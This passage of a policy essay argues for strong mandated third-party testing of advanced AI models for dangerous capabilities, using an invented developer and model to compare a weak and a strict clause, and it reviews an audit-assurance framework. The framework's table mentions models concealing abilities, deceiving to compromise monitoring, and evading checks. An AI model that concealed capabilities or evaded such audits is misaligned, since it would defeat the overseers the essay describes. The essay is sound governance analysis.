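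The main difficulty is that few people can do this work, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclose them. An evaluator assigned by the regulator may also know less about the model than one chosen by the company.

Someone also has to check the evaluators, as Desai argued about the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be like the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. New York's experience supports a second layer of review, since the comptroller found potential problems that the city had missed.

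### Don't let the developer block publication

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5, and some New York employers never posted the audits they had paid for. Under a strong mandate, the evaluator would send the full report to the regulator and publish the results itself, including the number of attempts, the limits on each attempt and the exact model version. The regulator would decide which hazardous details to withhold. The developer could correct factual errors and add a reply. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection that keeps old reports available, which would prevent anyone from quietly replacing them.

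Companies that expect evaluators to publish everything may tell them less and run fewer tests of their own. New York's employers did roughly this when a bad ratio could be used against them in court. Limiting mandatory publication to the required tests would leave developers free to investigate other problems privately, but the public would miss some of what they found.

### Check the test and pay for the data

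The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, although biology tests had suggested a large one. A mandate should therefore require evidence that models with higher test scores give attackers more real help. For biology, this evidence could come from trials with harmless stand-ins, and for cybersecurity, from comparing scores with known attacks.

The regulator should organize validation trials, because one developer has too few models to validate a test alone. If a trial costs $1.9 million, as the largest one did, two trials a year would cost each of six companies about $630,000 a year. New models may come out before a trial ends, so trials are more useful for deciding which tests to trust than for approving a particular model.

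Validation also needs records. Los Angeles stopped sending California its pretrial data during a computer upgrade, and most public reports of AI-assisted attacks don't name the model. Developers should have to report confirmed misuse by model and version, and the levy should pay for someone to combine the reports. Collecting whole conversations would intrude on users' privacy, so developers should by default report only counts and short descriptions of confirmed cases. The reports would still miss undetected misuse.

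### State what follows from each result

San Francisco's nonprofit asked for changes after researchers found signs of bias in the Public Safety Assessment, but the law didn't require a response. An AI mandate should require the developer to state in its filed plan what it will do if the model passes, fails or gets an unclear result.

A threshold may be wrong, in which case an automatic response would enforce the mistake. Developers should therefore be able to depart from the plan, but not too easily. In Kentucky, judges could set aside the presumption of release with a few words, and they did so most of the time. A developer should have to publish its evidence for departing from the plan, and the regulator should be able to reject the departure.

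The response should also depend on how well researchers have validated the test. If a model fails an unproven test, the mandate might require monitoring and a better test, but withholding the model for months should require stronger evidence. Passing an unproven test should not be enough to remove existing safeguards.

New Mexico's researchers could not check a pretrial risk tool in four of six districts but still recommended keeping it. In dangerous-capability evaluations, an unclear result should count as a fail until further testing resolves it. If unclear results counted as passes, a developer could benefit from testing badly. Brundage and colleagues similarly say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

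The drawback is that some harmless models will have unnecessary safeguards. Unless the mandate defines "unclear" numerically, that could happen to every harmless model, because no test can rule out all danger.

### A weak clause and a strong one

Legislators could write a mandate like this, and it would sound reasonable:

> A developer must periodically assess its advanced models for dangerous capabilities, using appropriate methods and, where feasible, independent experts. It must publish a summary of the results and take appropriate measures.

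The developer decides what "periodically", "appropriate" and "feasible" mean. A stronger version leaves it much less room:

A rigorous mandate should require developers to have each covered model tested before release, before any listed change takes effect, and at least every six months. Before testing, the developer must file a plan that states the tasks, the definition of success, the number of attempts, and the action it will take after a pass, a fail or an unclear result. An evaluator whom the regulator selects and pays must test a version that rarely refuses, with the tools and budget of the attacker described in the plan. The plan must give a model with a success rate of 10 percent or more at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If the evaluator cannot complete the plan, the result is unclear, and the developer must treat it as a fail until further tests resolve it. The evaluator must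 publish the results, methods and number of attempts within 30 days. The regulator may withhold hazardous details, and the developer may correct errors but may not block publication. Each year the regulator must publish evidence on whether each test predicts real help to attackers, and developers must supply data and share the cost.

The 10 percent figure is only an example. Regulators would choose a lower one for a more dangerous task.

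Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, has a new model called Heron. With good tools, Heron breaks into a certain simulated company network in 15 percent of attempts, but nobody knows this yet.

Larkfield could arguably comply with the weak clause in the following way. Its own staff make five attempts, which have a 44 percent chance of all failing even with good tools. All five fail, and Larkfield publishes a sentence saying it found no evidence that Heron can break into company networks. It then releases Heron without extra safeguards. Two months later it gives Heron new tools that double its success rate, and schedules the next test for the following year.

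Under the strong clause, Larkfield files a plan for 46 attempts that allows at most one success. If Heron fails, Larkfield will offer its cybersecurity features only to customers it has vetted. The evaluator records seven successes, so Heron fails and the restriction applies. The new tools later trigger another test before customers can use them.

If the simulated network had broken down after 20 failed attempts, the result would have been unclear, because a model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts has a 12 percent chance of failing 20 in a row. Larkfield would have had to restrict Heron until the evaluator finished the other 26 attempts.

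The strong clause also causes more false alarms. The table assumes that Larkfield's staff would treat any success as a fail, though the weak clause doesn't require this.

| | Weak clause, 5 attempts | Strong clause, 46 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Heron passes | 44% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a safer model, with a 2% success rate, fails | 10% | 23% |

More attempts could reduce the false alarms, but Larkfield would have to set the number in advance. Suppose it had planned 29 attempts with no successes allowed, then added 17 more after seeing one success. A model with a 10 percent success rate would have about a 7 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent.

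### Comparison with Brundage and colleagues' proposal

Brundage and colleagues agree with most of these rules for conducting audits. Their contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could gain work from more auditing, though not every contributor endorses every claim. The paper describes four levels of assurance, or how much confidence an audit justifies.

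| Level | Time and estimated cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the auditor's sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Continuous, over several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
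| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Level 1 would be too weak for the strong clause because it can miss abilities that take skill to bring out. Their example of a Level 1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Larkfield published a similar conclusion about Heron under the weak clause.

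Their proposal goes further than the strong clause in another respect, because auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. At Level 2 they could confirm that the company followed its own rules for a release. A mandate limited to testing models would miss a company that ran good tests and then ignored the results, unless the regulator checked the company's actions against its filed plan.

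One approach puts less weight on fixed consequences and relies on insurers, investors and government buyers to reward good audits. This is more flexible, but it depends on those groups caring about the dangers the audits are meant to detect. An insurer might care more about frequent small claims than about a rare catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

They also want auditors to make sure that tests measure what they are supposed to measure and reflect real use. The strong clause also requires comparing scores with what happens outside the test. Their framework mainly concerns models that developers keep on their own computers, not ones that anyone can download.

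### Would a strong mandate do more harm than good?

Heavy mandates can entrench large firms because an audit costs about the same whatever the company's size. A $1 million audit would take about 0.17 percent of annual revenue at Larkfield, which brings in $600 million, but 5 percent at a company that brings in $20 million. A levy proportional to revenue would help. At 0.2 percent, Larkfield would pay $1.2 million and the small company $40,000. Small companies would still face delays and paperwork, so the mandate should cover only the most capable models. It should not exempt a small company that has such a model, because the danger doesn't depend on revenue.

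A mandate could also slow useful work. If a company releases a model every two months and each release has to wait for a three-week evaluation, the company spends 18 weeks of the year waiting. Starting the evaluation during training would shorten the wait. A deeper audit of the company that takes several months can't precede every release, so it should happen once or twice a year, with quicker tests for each model. The remaining delay could do serious harm if the model would have helped doctors or people defending computer networks. Regulators could let these users have early access under supervision.

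The most serious objection is that a law could lock in immature methods. Local Law 144's rules did something like this. For software that scores applicants, auditors must report how many people in each group score above the median, but employers choose their own cutoffs. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the auditor would report an impact ratio of 1, even if an employer interviews only the top 5 percent and nearly all of them are men.

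Audits that miss the real problem can also give false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were free from bias, but the published version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group.

To avoid this, legislators should put the purpose and the duties to publish and to act in the law itself, and leave the choice of tests to the regulator. Approval of each test should expire after a year unless the regulator finds evidence that the test still works. Brundage and colleagues likewise want evaluators to choose their own methods, so that a standard doesn't lock in poor ones. This flexibility makes results harder to compare, so evaluators should run the old and new tests on some of the same models.

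Legislators could instead wait to see what companies do voluntarily. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as self-regulation. The six signatories could write most of the strong clause into their contracts with auditors, which would show how much the rules cost before a law imposed them. But the companies could also leave out the rules they like least, such as publication they can't block.
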